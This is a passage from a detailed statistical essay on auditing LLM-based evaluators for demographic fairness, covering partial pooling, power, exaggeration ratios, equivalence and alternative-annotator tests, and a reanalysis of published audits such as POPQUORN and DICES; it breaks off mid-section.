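Gelman and colleagues argue that hierarchical models usually make corrections for multiple testing unnecessary. A Bonferroni correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens the interval. Pooling moves the estimates closer together, which makes the differences between them smaller relative to their standard errors. For two groups with equal standard errors $s$, pooling multiplies the *z* value of their difference by

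$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/\tau^2}}.$$

The strictness of a hierarchical model depends on how noisy the data are, not on how many tests the auditor runs. With $s$ = 0.06 and $\tau$ = 0.03, a raw difference has to reach 4.4 standard errors to remain significant, which is as strict as a Bonferroni correction for about 4,000 tests. If $s$ is only half of $\tau$, the threshold is 2.2 standard errors, close to the 1.96 needed without any correction (own calculations).

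Gelman and colleagues compared uncorrected tests with a hierarchical model in simulations based on a study of coaching for a college entrance exam in eight schools. They checked all 28 pairs of schools for differences in each of 1,000 simulated datasets. When true effects varied little between schools, they declared at least one difference in 47% of the datasets using uncorrected tests, and only 63% of the declared differences had the right direction. Using the hierarchical model, they declared at least one in 5% of the datasets, and 89% had the right direction.

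This reliability came with some loss of power. The model declared 0.5% of all comparisons significant, against 7% for uncorrected tests. When the true effects varied twice as much, it declared 3% significant, against 12%. A Bonferroni correction would have found about 0.4% significant in the first case and 1.6% in the second (own calculation). Pooling did about as well as Bonferroni when differences were small, and found nearly twice as many significant differences when they were larger. This is good evidence for the method when its assumptions hold, as they did in the simulation.

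But pooling protects against false findings only for the effects that the model pools. Estimating all parameters simultaneously is not enough, because a single regression with ten unpooled group coefficients produces about as many false findings as ten separate tests. Luettgau and colleagues nevertheless give simultaneous estimation as the reason their framework needs no correction for multiple comparisons. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general claims, cites Gelman and colleagues as a reason to skip a correction. Its model pools individual participants and conclusions, which does not shrink the comparisons between laypeople, scientists and language models. Homan and colleagues likewise pooled raters and conversations but not the coefficients for race and its combinations, so their 35 combinations had little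 protection against false findings.

Pooling also doesn't cap the family-wise error rate. Suppose eight of ten groups have no gap, and the other two have gaps of 0.22 in opposite directions. Those two gaps make the estimated spread between groups large, so the model shrinks all the estimates very little. With a standard error of 0.03, the chance of at least one false finding among the eight is 28%, compared with 34% without pooling (own calculation). Gelman and colleagues would not be troubled by this, because they doubt that true differences are ever exactly zero and care more about getting the direction right. An auditor who must control the family-wise error rate still needs a separate correction.

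### How pooling can fail a small group

Suppose the true gaps are typically 0.03, but the evaluator's true agreement with one small group is 0.10 below average. With a standard error of 0.06, an uncorrected test has a 38% chance of detecting the gap, and a Bonferroni correction for ten tests lowers this to 13%. With pooling, the chance is 0.3%. If the same gap affected a large group with a standard error of 0.02, the pooled analysis would detect it more than 99% of the time (own calculations, holding the spread between groups at 0.03).

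When the assumed spread is right, pooling reduces the typical error across the groups as a whole from 0.06 to 0.027. But for the group whose true gap is 0.10, it raises the typical error from 0.06 to 0.08 (own calculations).

An auditor who already has a reason to expect a gap should include that reason in the model. For example, if the evaluator's training data contained little text in some raters' first language, she can add a coefficient for language. The model will then pool the estimates for those groups towards the value predicted from language rather than towards the overall average. She should also publish the raw estimates next to the pooled ones so that readers can see how much pooling changed them.

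The spread between groups is hard to estimate. Even if an auditor knew the agreement gap for each of four groups exactly, an observed spread of 0.03 would be compatible with an underlying spread of about 0.02 to 0.11. Noisy estimates make the problem worse. If ten groups have a true spread of 0.03 and standard errors of 0.06, the simplest estimate of the spread is zero in 38% of audits, and every group then gets the same pooled estimate. With four groups, this happens in about half of audits (own calculations).

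In the coaching study, too, the most likely value for the spread was zero. Gelman and colleagues avoided complete pooling by averaging over all plausible spreads. With few groups, however, which spreads are plausible depends heavily on the prior.

Priors that are harmless in a large study can determine the result in a small one. In two of their three examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts the spread between domains at roughly 0.1 in log odds, or about 1.6 percentage points when agreement is 80%. One language model in their data scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, which differ by far more than the prior implies, but the prior did no harm because thousands of answers outweighed it.

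Suppose an auditor used that prior for groups of raters, and the evaluator agreed with 80% of judgments overall but with only 18 of 30 (60%) independent judgments from one small group. With a spread of 0.1, the pooled estimate for that group is 79%, which nearly eliminates the gap. With a spread of 0.5, it is 68% (own calculations). The auditor should repeat the analysis with several priors, and if the conclusion changes, the data are inconclusive.

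Auditors can also declare small groups equal too easily. Luettgau and colleagues suggest treating two results as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If an evaluator matches 8,000 of 10,000 judgments from one group and seven of ten from another, the intervals are about 79% to 81% and 39% to 89% (own calculation). The rule would call these results equivalent, although the second group's true rate could be 40 points lower.

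### How small a group can be

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* tests each group against everyone else without pooling. For an agreement audit, the auditor would count matches and mismatches inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, she uses the usual normal approximation. Otherwise she uses a Bayesian method, the Dirichlet-multinomial model. It works like the earlier Bayesian interval for small samples, except that its prior makes every division of the data among the four counts equally likely, which amounts to adding 1 to each count. She declares a gap if the 95% interval excludes zero.

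The cut-off of 30 is not critical. In one dataset, the total number of gaps declared across repeated tests was nearly the same for every cut-off from 10 to 1,000.

The paper calls the group sizes at which no result could be significant the "no-power" zone. In its example, a model gives 90% of people an unfavourable prediction. To show that the model disadvantages a group, an auditor needs at least 35 members of that group, even if all of them receive unfavourable predictions. Similarly, if an evaluator agrees with 90% of judgments overall, the auditor needs at least 35 judgments from a group to show that the evaluator agrees with that group more often (own calculation).

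These counts are the minimums for detecting anything, and they do not give good power. If the evaluator truly agrees with the group 95% of the time and with everyone else 90% of the time, the chance that all 35 judgments match is only 17% (own calculation). The counts also assume independent judgments, so 35 judgments from two people would not be enough.

The test can also err in the opposite direction, by declaring a gap too easily. If the evaluator agrees with 90% of all judgments, a single mismatch in a group with only one judgment is enough to declare a gap, because the prior makes low agreement as plausible as high agreement. Even with no real gap, such a mismatch would occur 10% of the time. The problem is milder in somewhat larger groups. In one of the paper's examples, 30% of all predictions are unfavourable, and a group of ten needs at least six unfavourable predictions to count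 as disadvantaged. That happens by chance 4.7% of the time, about twice the intended 2.5% (own calculations, assuming plentiful data on everyone else).

The paper compares priors using a model that predicts who has a high income. These are the 95% intervals for the gap between a group's share of high-income predictions and everyone else's:

| People in the group | Normal approximation | Flat prior | Strong prior based on training data |
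|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.20 to −0.19 | −0.19 to 0.49 | −0.20 to 0.00 |
| 12 | −0.27 to 0.04 | −0.18 to 0.18 | −0.16 to 0.01 |
| 210 | −0.18 to −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.12 | −0.18 to −0.13 |
| 1,522 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.14 to −0.11 |

All three methods give nearly the same answer for the two larger groups. For the group of two, the normal approximation is far too precise, and whether a gap of +0.40 is plausible depends on the prior.

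Group size affects which gaps an audit finds even when groups are much larger than this. In the simulated health data of *KAISEN*, the rank correlation between the size of a gap and how often it reached significance was 0.56. Dividing each gap by its minimum detectable gap raised the correlation to 0.78.

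## Showing that a gap is absent, and why weak studies exaggerate gaps

People misread small audits by taking a non-significant result as proof that the evaluator is fair, or by taking a significant gap at face value when the estimate is probably much too large. To show that an evaluator is fair, an auditor needs a test designed to show that any gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, and usually a lot of data.

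### Why significant gaps are too large

Suppose an auditor compares two groups of 11 raters, and the true gap between their average correlations with the evaluator is 0.03. If raters vary as much as they did in the DICES data, the standard error is 0.046. Her estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.09 (1.96 × 0.046) from zero. The chance of that is about 10%, and any such estimate is at least three times the true gap in size (own calculation).

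Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which in an audit means naming the wrong group as the disadvantaged one. These are the values for a standard error of 0.046 (own calculations with their formulas):

| True gap | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
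|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 0.11 | 11 | 27% |
| 0.03 | 10% | 0.11 | 3.7 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 0.12 | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 0.09 | 50% | 0.13 | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| 0.13 | 81% | 0.15 | 1.1 | under 0.1% |

The values in the third column barely change. In a weak study, the size of a significant estimate depends mostly on the significance threshold and only a little on the true gap.

Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2012 survey in which women's voting preferences differed by 17 percentage points between phases of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They consider 2 points a generous guess at the true difference, since few voters change their minds during a campaign. If the true difference were 2 points, the survey would have 6% power, and a statistically significant result would overstate the difference almost tenfold on average and have the wrong sign 24% of the time.

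Weak studies are also common in medicine. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimates that the median clinical trial in its collection had 13% power, and that significant results at that power overstate effects by a factor of about 2.9. Card and colleagues found similar exaggeration when they simulated comparisons of language classifiers.

Exaggerated gaps also lead auditors to recruit too few raters. An auditor who believes a published gap of 0.11 would recruit about 15 raters per group to replicate it. If the true gap is 0.03, she needs 200 per group (own calculation).

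The bias comes entirely from selection. The estimates are correct on average across all possible samples, but the average is too large if only the significant ones are kept. Picking the largest gap has a similar effect, even without a significance test. If ten groups have no gaps and each independent estimate has a standard error of 0.046, the largest estimate exceeds 0.08 in either direction more than half the time (own calculation). Publishing the estimate for every group therefore removes much of the problem.

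Partial pooling also reduces exaggeration. If true gaps are typically about 0.03, pooling shrinks a significant estimate of 0.11 to 0.03 (own calculation). But *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) warns that a badly chosen prior can leave most of the exaggeration or even increase it.

Researchers disagree about how much to use exaggeration ratios. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman described their value as rhetorical and said he would not use the method in practice. This surprised Lakens because the 2014 paper recommends the calculations both before and after a study. The ratios are probably most useful as a warning. An auditor cannot correct her estimate by dividing it by the ratio, because the ratio depends on the true gap, which she doesn't know.

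### Power calculated after the study

Researchers sometimes explain a non-significant result by calculating "observed power", the power their study had to detect the gap they observed. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, call this approach "fundamentally flawed". The P value completely determines observed power, as University of Virginia Library's *Post Hoc Power Calculations Are Not Useful* explains. The invented audit that estimated a gap of 0.04 had a P value of 0.18, which gives an observed power of 27%. Every study with that P value gets 27%, however many comments it used. A P value of 0.05 gives 50%, so every non-significant study gets less than 50% and looks underpowered, even one large enough to rule out any gap that matters (own calculations).

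Calculating observed power is just as misleading for significant results, because the exaggerated gap makes the study look adequately powered. In the example with 11 raters per group, a typical significant estimate of 0.11 gives an observed power of 67%, but the real power was 10% (own calculation).

Calculating power after the data are in is legitimate if the assumed gap comes from outside those data. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that critics of observed power should not condemn every power analysis done after a study. Gelman and Carlin agree when this condition is met.

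They also object to using the smallest effect that would matter, because the true effect may be much smaller. Suppose an auditor cares only about gaps of 0.10 or more and plans for 80% power at that size. If the true gap is 0.03, she has a 13% chance of a significant result, and a significant estimate would overstate the gap by a factor of 2.9 on average (own calculation). The smallest gap that matters is the right basis for planning, but the auditor also needs a realistic guess at the true gap to judge how far to trust a significant estimate.

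For a non-significant result, the minimum detectable gap is more informative than observed power because it depends on the study's precision and not on the estimate. *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), a commentary on Hoenig and Heisey's paper, defends the minimum detectable gap as a decent rough guide but prefers the confidence interval. The interval is better because it also uses the estimate. With a standard error of 0.03, the minimum detectable gap is 0.084 whatever the estimate. An estimate of zero gives an interval from −0.06 to 0.06, which rules out a gap of 0.08, while an estimate of 0.05 gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.11, which includes 0.08 (own calculations).

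### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

An equivalence test turns this use of the interval into a formal decision. The auditor first fixes a margin $M$, the largest gap she would accept. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least $M$ in either direction. She runs one 5% test against a gap of $M$ and another against a gap of $-M$, and declares equivalence only if she rejects both. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-M$ and $M$.

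A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two tests. It can show that the evaluator's agreement with older raters is at most $M$ lower than its agreement with younger ones, but it places no limit on a gap in the other direction. It suits an audit meant to protect one particular group.

With a true gap of $\delta$ in the harmful direction, 80% power in a non-inferiority test requires

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.84)^2(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}{(M-\delta)^2}$$

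independent items per group. An equivalence test has two ways to fail. When the true gap is zero, they are equally likely, and 1.28 replaces 0.84. For an evaluator that agrees with about 80% of judgments, the required numbers are as follows (own calculations):

| Margin | True gap | Items per group, non-inferiority | Items per group, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 200 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 790 | 1,100 |
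| 0.05 | 0.02 | 2,280 | 2,280 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 4,950 | 6,850 |

Showing that a perfectly fair evaluator's gap is smaller than 0.05 takes about as much data as detecting a gap of 0.05, which required 1,090 items per group. But few evaluators are perfectly fair, and a true gap of 0.02 doubles the number of items needed, even though it is well below 0.05.

Small studies have almost no chance of passing an equivalence test. In the invented audit, the standard error of 0.03 makes the 90% interval 0.099 wide, so it fits between −0.05 and 0.05 only if the estimate is almost exactly zero. A perfectly fair evaluator would pass about 2% of the time. Audits that compare groups of raters are similarly limited by the number of raters. With the DICES spread, showing that two groups' average correlations differ by less than 0.05 takes about 78 raters per group. With 11 per group, no result could establish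 equivalence within a margin below 0.075 (own calculations).

### Justifying the margin

Almost any evaluator passes if the margin is wide enough, so the auditor has to choose the margin before seeing the results and justify it. In a fairness audit, the natural basis for the margin is the harm it would allow. If an evaluator labels a million comments a year for one group, a margin of 0.02 tolerates 20,000 more labels that the group's members would reject than if the evaluator served them as well as everyone else. Another possible basis is the gap in the human process that the evaluator replaces, which Singh and colleagues propose as a tolerance, but this accepts whatever unfairness that process already had.

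Researchers who test whether an LLM can replace human raters usually justify the margin by cost. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends a margin of 0.1 when the LLM would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts, because replacing more expensive people saves more. It allows other values if researchers can justify them by the cost of the work, the raters' expertise or the consequences of mistakes. The defaults are based partly on which margins separated the LLMs it tested, since nearly all of them failed below 0.05 and nearly all passed above 0.3.

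That reasoning doesn't apply to fairness, because whoever runs the evaluator keeps the savings while the people whose judgments it reproduces less well bear the loss. A margin that separates today's models into passes and failures also doesn't measure how much harm a gap of that size does.

### The alternative annotator test

The alternative annotator test compares an LLM with each human rater in turn:

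1. Set one rater aside. For each item this person judged, measure how closely that rater's label and the LLM's label match the labels of the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is higher than the rater's share minus the margin, using a paired *t*-test across items.
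4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the P values with a stricter version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that allows for dependent tests.
5. Count the raters for whom the LLM's result is significant. The LLM passes if they make up at least half.

The paper recommends at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. In resampled data from ten datasets, the best LLM usually needed fewer than 100 items to begin passing with a margin of 0.2, and between 100 and 150 with a margin of 0.1. In three of the datasets, it failed at the 0.1 margin regardless of the number of items.

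Such small numbers are enough because the margins are large. Suppose the LLM and a rater are equally good: each does better on 20% of items, and they tie on the other 60%. The test then needs about 62 items for 80% power against this one rater with a margin of 0.2, but 250 with a margin of 0.1 and 990 with a margin of 0.05 (own calculations, before the correction for several raters). It needs fewer items if the LLM is better than the rater.

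A pass is also weak evidence about small groups, because the LLM has to beat only half of the raters and could lose to every member of a group that makes up less than half of the panel. The paper acknowledges that in tasks such as detecting hate speech, the one rater who notices the offence often comes from an underrepresented group, and it proposes a version of the test that gives minority opinions more weight.

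### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each rating, and each rater should have judged at least 30 items. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test for data in which each person rates only a few items, or in which nobody recorded who gave which rating. It checks whether a panel of raters still agrees about as well after the LLM takes one person's place:

1. Draw a new sample of items from the data, with replacement.
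2. Draw three human ratings for each item.
3. Make a copy of this panel in which the LLM's label replaces one of the three ratings, chosen at random.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for both panels, subtract the human panel's alpha from the mixed panel's, and add the margin.
5. Repeat this 300 times. The LLM passes if the 5th percentile of the results is above zero.

The margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement, $0.1\times(1-\alpha)$, so it is wider for tasks on which people disagree more, and it can be lenient. In the DICES data, alpha for the whole pool is 0.20, which gives a margin of 0.08, so the LLM can reduce agreement by up to 40% and still pass (own calculation). When human agreement is close to zero, even random labels can pass, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

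They tested 18 LLMs on 20 datasets. With the best prompt for each, the LLMs passed in 95 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Simulations suggested that about 100 items are often enough. An LLM that made fewer errors than the simulated humans passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200, and one that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. On the real datasets, LLMs that passed with 300 items had typically begun to pass at about 111.

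The real-data figure covers only LLMs that eventually passed, so it doesn't measure how many acceptable ones still failed at 300 items. The simulated figure is for LLMs that are better than people. Omar and colleagues also tried an equivalence version of the test, which an LLM fails if it changes the panel's agreement too much in either direction. Even with a slightly wider margin, an LLM exactly as error-prone as the humans passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300. Showing that an evaluator is neither better nor worse than a group's own members therefore takes far more than 100 items.

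Whether an LLM passes also depends on the test. On the DICES conversations, nine of 11 LLMs passed the alternative annotator test, four passed AltRA-Test, and two passed an older equivalence test.

### Did three LLMs fail Latinx raters?

An LLM can pass on a whole pool of raters without representing everyone in it. In simulations with two groups of raters who held different views, LLMs that followed the larger group passed at high rates. Omar and colleagues therefore repeated the test within 13 groups of DICES raters, defined by age, education, gender or race. Of the four LLMs that had passed on the whole pool, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed among Latinx raters and in two other groups. All these failures were slight, but Omar and colleagues interpreted them as a real misalignment.

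The results don't establish that. Failing a non-inferiority test means only that the data did not rule out an unacceptable loss. Showing that one occurred would require the 95th percentile of the 300 results to be below zero. Here the 5th percentile was only just below zero, so most of the results were above zero. For the LLMs that passed on the whole pool, the 5th percentile was 0.05 to 0.06 below the average result. If the spread was similar among Latinx raters, the best estimate for these three LLMs was inside the margin by about 0.05 (own calculation). On this evidence, they were more likely acceptable than not.

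An acceptable LLM is also likely to fail at least one of 13 tests. If each test had 80% power and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only $0.8^{13}=5.5\%$ of the time. The real chance is higher because the tests share conversations and each rater belongs to four of the groups. If the correlation between tests were 0.5, the chance of passing all of them would be about 34%, so an acceptable LLM would still fail at least one test in about two audits out of three (own calculations). Omar and colleagues note that passing every test gets harder as the number of groups grows.

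It may seem telling that three LLMs failed in the same group. But they faced the same 22 people and the same conversations, so one unusual sample could have caused all three failures. The Latinx group was also the hardest to pass. The test compares the LLM with a typical member of the group, and Latinx raters agreed with one another more than any other group did, with an alpha of 0.25 compared with 0.14 among White raters. From the formulas in the paper, an LLM's own agreement with group members, measured on the same scale as alpha, has to exceed

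$$\alpha-0.15\,(1-\alpha).$$

That is about 0.14 for Latinx raters, 0.08 for the whole pool and 0.01 for White raters. An LLM whose agreement was 0.13 with all 13 groups would fall short only among Latinx raters (own derivation, assuming that the LLM and the raters use each label equally often). The failures therefore don't show that these LLMs agreed less with Latinx raters than with other groups.

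Careless raters may explain part of this difference in difficulty. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor-quality work. Careless ratings tend to lower a group's internal agreement, which makes the test easier to pass. None of the 19 were Latinx, so this effect applies to every racial group except Latinx raters.

The test also leaves out the uncertainty from having only 22 Latinx raters. It resamples conversations and redraws the ratings for each one, but it never resamples the raters. Different raters could have reversed some of the passes as well, including those in the smallest group, which had seven raters. Eight of the 13 groups also had an alpha below the recommended minimum of 0.2 (own count), so Gemma's lack of failures is weaker evidence than it looks.

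The test is noisier than it needs to be because it uses only three ratings per conversation at a time, even when a group has dozens. Omar and colleagues repeated the pooled test on six datasets with panels of ten. Six of the 55 verdicts changed, all from fail to pass, and three of those were on DICES. Panel size can therefore change the verdict when a result is near the threshold.

An auditor could check this directly by drawing many random sets of 22 raters from the whole pool and running the same test on each. If the three LLMs often fail narrowly with random sets, the failures have little to do with the raters being Latinx. If they almost never do, Omar and colleagues have found a real difference, but the auditor would still need to determine whether it comes from how the LLMs judge or from how closely Latinx raters agree with one another.

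## Published audits of whose judgments a model reproduces

Published audits most often find that language models match White raters' judgments more closely than Black raters'. The evidence is weaker than the number of audits suggests, because several reuse the same dataset, in which only about 32 Black people judged offensiveness. Findings about gender, age, education and Asian raters differ between audits, and some are based on very few people.

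### Six audits and their data

Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced POPQUORN, the dataset that these audits share. They recruited people to match the US population in sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, 506 different people rated how polite 3,718 work emails were. Each person judged about 50 items.

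A representative sample of this size contains few people from minorities. Assuming equal workloads, we estimate from the published shares of ratings that about 32 Black, 19 Asian and 190 White people judged comments, and about 63 Black, 33 Asian and 370 White people judged emails.

Four audits used the POPQUORN ratings. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with each group's average rating. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o and Claude with individual ratings. Alipour and colleagues analysed POPQUORN as one of five datasets, and Occhipinti and colleagues took two of their three tasks from it.

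Two audits collected their own ratings. *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied hate speech and social acceptability, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studied harmful images.

The last column of this table contains our own calculations, which the following sections explain:

| Audit | Raters | Items and ratings per item | Main claim | Uncertainty reported | Could the data detect the gap? |
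|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santy and colleagues | 412 for hate speech | 299 posts, 15 each | Models align most with Western, White, college-educated and younger people | In a reanalysis, intervals from resampled ratings | Asian–White: only a gap above about 0.11 |
| Sun and colleagues | About 190 White, 32 Black and 19 Asian for comments (estimated) | 1,500 comments, 8.7 each; 3,718 emails, 6.7 each | Models are closer to White raters, and to women on politeness | Regression with an item term but no rater term | Unclear for race, because the measure makes small groups look farther away |
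| Schäfer and colleagues | The same people; the paper lists ratings per group, not raters | The same items, 3 ratings drawn for each | Models are 0.14 to 0.22 points closer to White than to Black raters, with no gender gap | Regression with rater and item terms | Black–White: yes, narrowly. Gender: only a gap above about 0.09 points |
| Alipour and colleagues | 8,837 in five datasets; group sizes published only as shares | 85,920 items, 2.3 to 15 each | Only the Black–White gap is consistent | Steiger's test with Holm's correction; intervals from resampled ratings | Unknown without group sizes |
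| Occhipinti and colleagues | 971 in three tasks; numbers by race not published | 7,210 texts, 6 each | White–Black gaps of 0.089 and 0.047 | Intervals from resampled averages, not raters | Unknown overall; on offensiveness, probably only a gap above 0.04 |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 637, about 21 in each of 30 groups | 1,000 images, 32 each | One small model agrees weakly with every group | None for group differences | Not the observed Black–White gap of 0.02 |

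### The Black–White gap in POPQUORN

Sun and colleagues measured the distance between a model's rating and a group's average rating. All nine models were closer to White raters than to Black or Asian raters on both tasks. However, each comment had far fewer ratings from Black people than from White people, so the average for Black raters was much noisier.

That noise is enough to create a sizeable gap between groups. Suppose a model's typical error is 0.8 points for every group, and individual ratings scatter by about one point around a comment's true average. The model would still appear about 0.25 points farther from Black raters than from White ones (own calculation).

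A comparison between two sets of human ratings, with no language model involved, shows the same pattern. The comments in POPQUORN came from an older dataset, Ruddit, which already had human offensiveness scores. Pei and Jurgens found that those scores correlated at 0.66 with White raters' averages and at about 0.4 with Black and Asian raters' averages. They inferred that the original Ruddit raters were probably White.

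The number of ratings could explain much of the difference more simply. Krippendorff's alpha for the comments was 0.29, which is roughly the reliability of a single rating. At that reliability, a score that matched all groups equally well and correlated at 0.66 with White averages would correlate at only about 0.46 with Black averages and 0.44 with Asian averages (own calculation).

Alipour and colleagues reported correlations of 0.67, 0.42 and 0.48 between GPT-4o mini and the three groups. After the same correction, the model's gap with Asian raters disappears, but a gap of roughly 0.1 with Black raters remains (own calculation, assuming that single ratings are equally reliable in each group).

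Schäfer and colleagues provide better evidence, because they measured how far each model's ratings were from individual raters' ratings and included a term for each rater. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings were 0.22 points farther from Black raters' ratings than from White raters', and Claude's were 0.19 points farther. The gaps for politeness were 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude.

Claude's offensiveness gap and both politeness gaps had P values between 0.001 and 0.01, so each estimate was 2.6 to 3.3 standard errors from zero. This implies a standard error of about 0.065 points on offensiveness and 0.05 on politeness, and minimum detectable gaps of about 0.18 and 0.14 (own calculation). The study had barely enough power to detect gaps of the size that Schäfer and colleagues report, and estimates this close to the minimum detectable gap are probably somewhat too large.

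They tested 17 traits for each model and task without correcting for multiple tests. But the gap appeared in two separate panels of people, with P < 0.01 in each, so multiple testing is unlikely to explain it.

### Why audits disagree about gender and Asian raters

Alipour and colleagues call the earlier findings contradictory. By their account, Sun and colleagues found that models' judgments were closest to those of White people and women, Schäfer and colleagues found no gender gap in the same ratings, and Santy and colleagues found that a model's judgments about hate speech were closer to those of Asian Americans than to those of White people.

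The disagreement about gender is mostly about statistical significance. Sun and colleagues first tested four models and put gender and racial biases in their paper's title. In 2025 they published a revised version with nine models, in which they describe the gender bias as minor and limited to politeness. Seven of the nine models were closer to women's ratings of politeness than to men's. Sun and colleagues' regression had no rater term, so it understated the uncertainty.

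Schäfer and colleagues similarly estimated that both of their models' politeness ratings were 0.05 points closer to women's than to men's, but the difference was not significant. With roughly 240 men and 250 women, the minimum detectable gap was about 0.09 points (own calculation), so the audit would usually have missed a gap of 0.05.

Occhipinti and colleagues found average gender gaps below 0.01 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, which is less than 0.04 points on the five-point scale. The three audits are therefore compatible. If models do agree more with women about politeness, the difference is around 1% of the scale.

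The findings about Asian raters are too imprecise to contradict each other. In Alipour and colleagues' reanalysis of the hate-speech data from *NLPositionality*, GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with White raters' averages and 0.65 with Asian raters' averages. Using majority votes instead of averages reversed the order, with correlations of 0.69 for White raters and 0.70 for Asian raters. In Schäfer and colleagues' estimates, Asian raters ranged from 0.08 points closer to model ratings than White raters were to 0.09 points farther away. With 19 Asian raters for offensiveness and 33 for politeness, the study could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.24 and 0.18 points, respectively (own calculation).

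Some of the confusion comes from how audits cite one another. The DICES safety audit found no significant demographic gaps and was too small to settle the question. Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless cite it as having found "significant demographic disparities in how well it correlates with different annotator groups". Alipour and colleagues correctly list it as showing no clear demographic pattern.

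### Five datasets and one consistent gap

Alipour and colleagues addressed the reliance on single datasets by analysing about 220,000 ratings of offensive language or hate speech from five sources. They compared two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with each group's average rating, rounded to the nearest label. These are the correlations for GPT-4o mini:

| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per item | Ratings per rater | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
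|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | 177 | 5.3 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | | |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 7,725 | 2.3 | 12 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| NLPositionality | 412 | 15 | 11 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| POPQUORN | 243 | 8.1 | 50 | 0.67 | 0.42 | | 0.48 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 280 | 2.5 | 391 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

They tested differences between groups with Steiger's test and corrected the P values with Holm's procedure. Only the Black–White gap was significant in the same direction in all five datasets. Other gaps changed direction between datasets. The models agreed more with women than with men in four datasets and less in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where they also agreed slightly more with Hispanic raters than with White ones.

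White raters greatly outnumbered Black raters in all five datasets, so noise in the group averages pushes the Black–White gap in the same direction every time. Finding the same gap in all five is therefore weaker evidence than it would normally be.

In Annotators with Attitudes, this noise could account for the whole gap between White and Black raters. GPT-4o mini had a correlation of 0.83 with the whole pool's averages and 0.80 with White raters' averages, which fits a single-rater reliability of about 0.5. At that reliability, its expected correlation with Black raters' averages is 0.73 even if it agrees equally with both groups, and the observed correlation was 0.72 (own calculation). In Measuring Hate Speech, all three minority groups usually had only one rating per comment, and their correlations with the model were all between 0.39 and 0.43.

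In the other two datasets outside POPQUORN, *NLPositionality* and the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the number of ratings is a less convincing explanation for the model's low correlation with Black raters. Hispanic raters supplied only slightly more ratings per post, yet the model's correlation with them was much higher. The weakness in these datasets is the small number of Black raters. They made up 4% of the Social Bias Inference Corpus and 7% of *NLPositionality*, or about 11 and 30 people if they did a typical amount of work (own estimate).

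The results also depend on how Alipour and colleagues combined the ratings. When they used majority votes instead of averages in POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation with White raters fell from 0.67 to about 0.55. Its correlation with Black raters stayed near 0.42 because most comments had at most one Black rater. With majority votes, Gemini's intervals for the Black–White gap also reached zero in Annotators with Attitudes and NLPositionality.

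### Intervals that leave out the raters

Alipour and colleagues calculated bootstrap intervals, but they describe resampling ratings rather than raters. Their intervals therefore omit most of the uncertainty about whether other people from the same groups would give similar results, and Steiger's test omits it too.

The omission matters most in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where each person gave about 390 ratings. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the correct standard error is about 4.5 times the reported one. The interval for the gender gap, 0.02 to 0.03 in favour of men, would then run from about zero to 0.05 (own calculation). The reversal of the gender gap in this dataset may therefore be due only to which 280 people took part.

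Alipour and colleagues also ran a permutation test, and every group's correlation with the models exceeded the correlations from shuffled data. This shows the models did better than chance for each group, but it doesn't test whether they did better for one group than for another.

### How much the confounders explain

Alipour and colleagues looked for confounders, which are factors other than group membership that make a model appear to agree more with one group. They switched to individual ratings and used logistic regression to predict whether a model and a rater gave exactly the same label.

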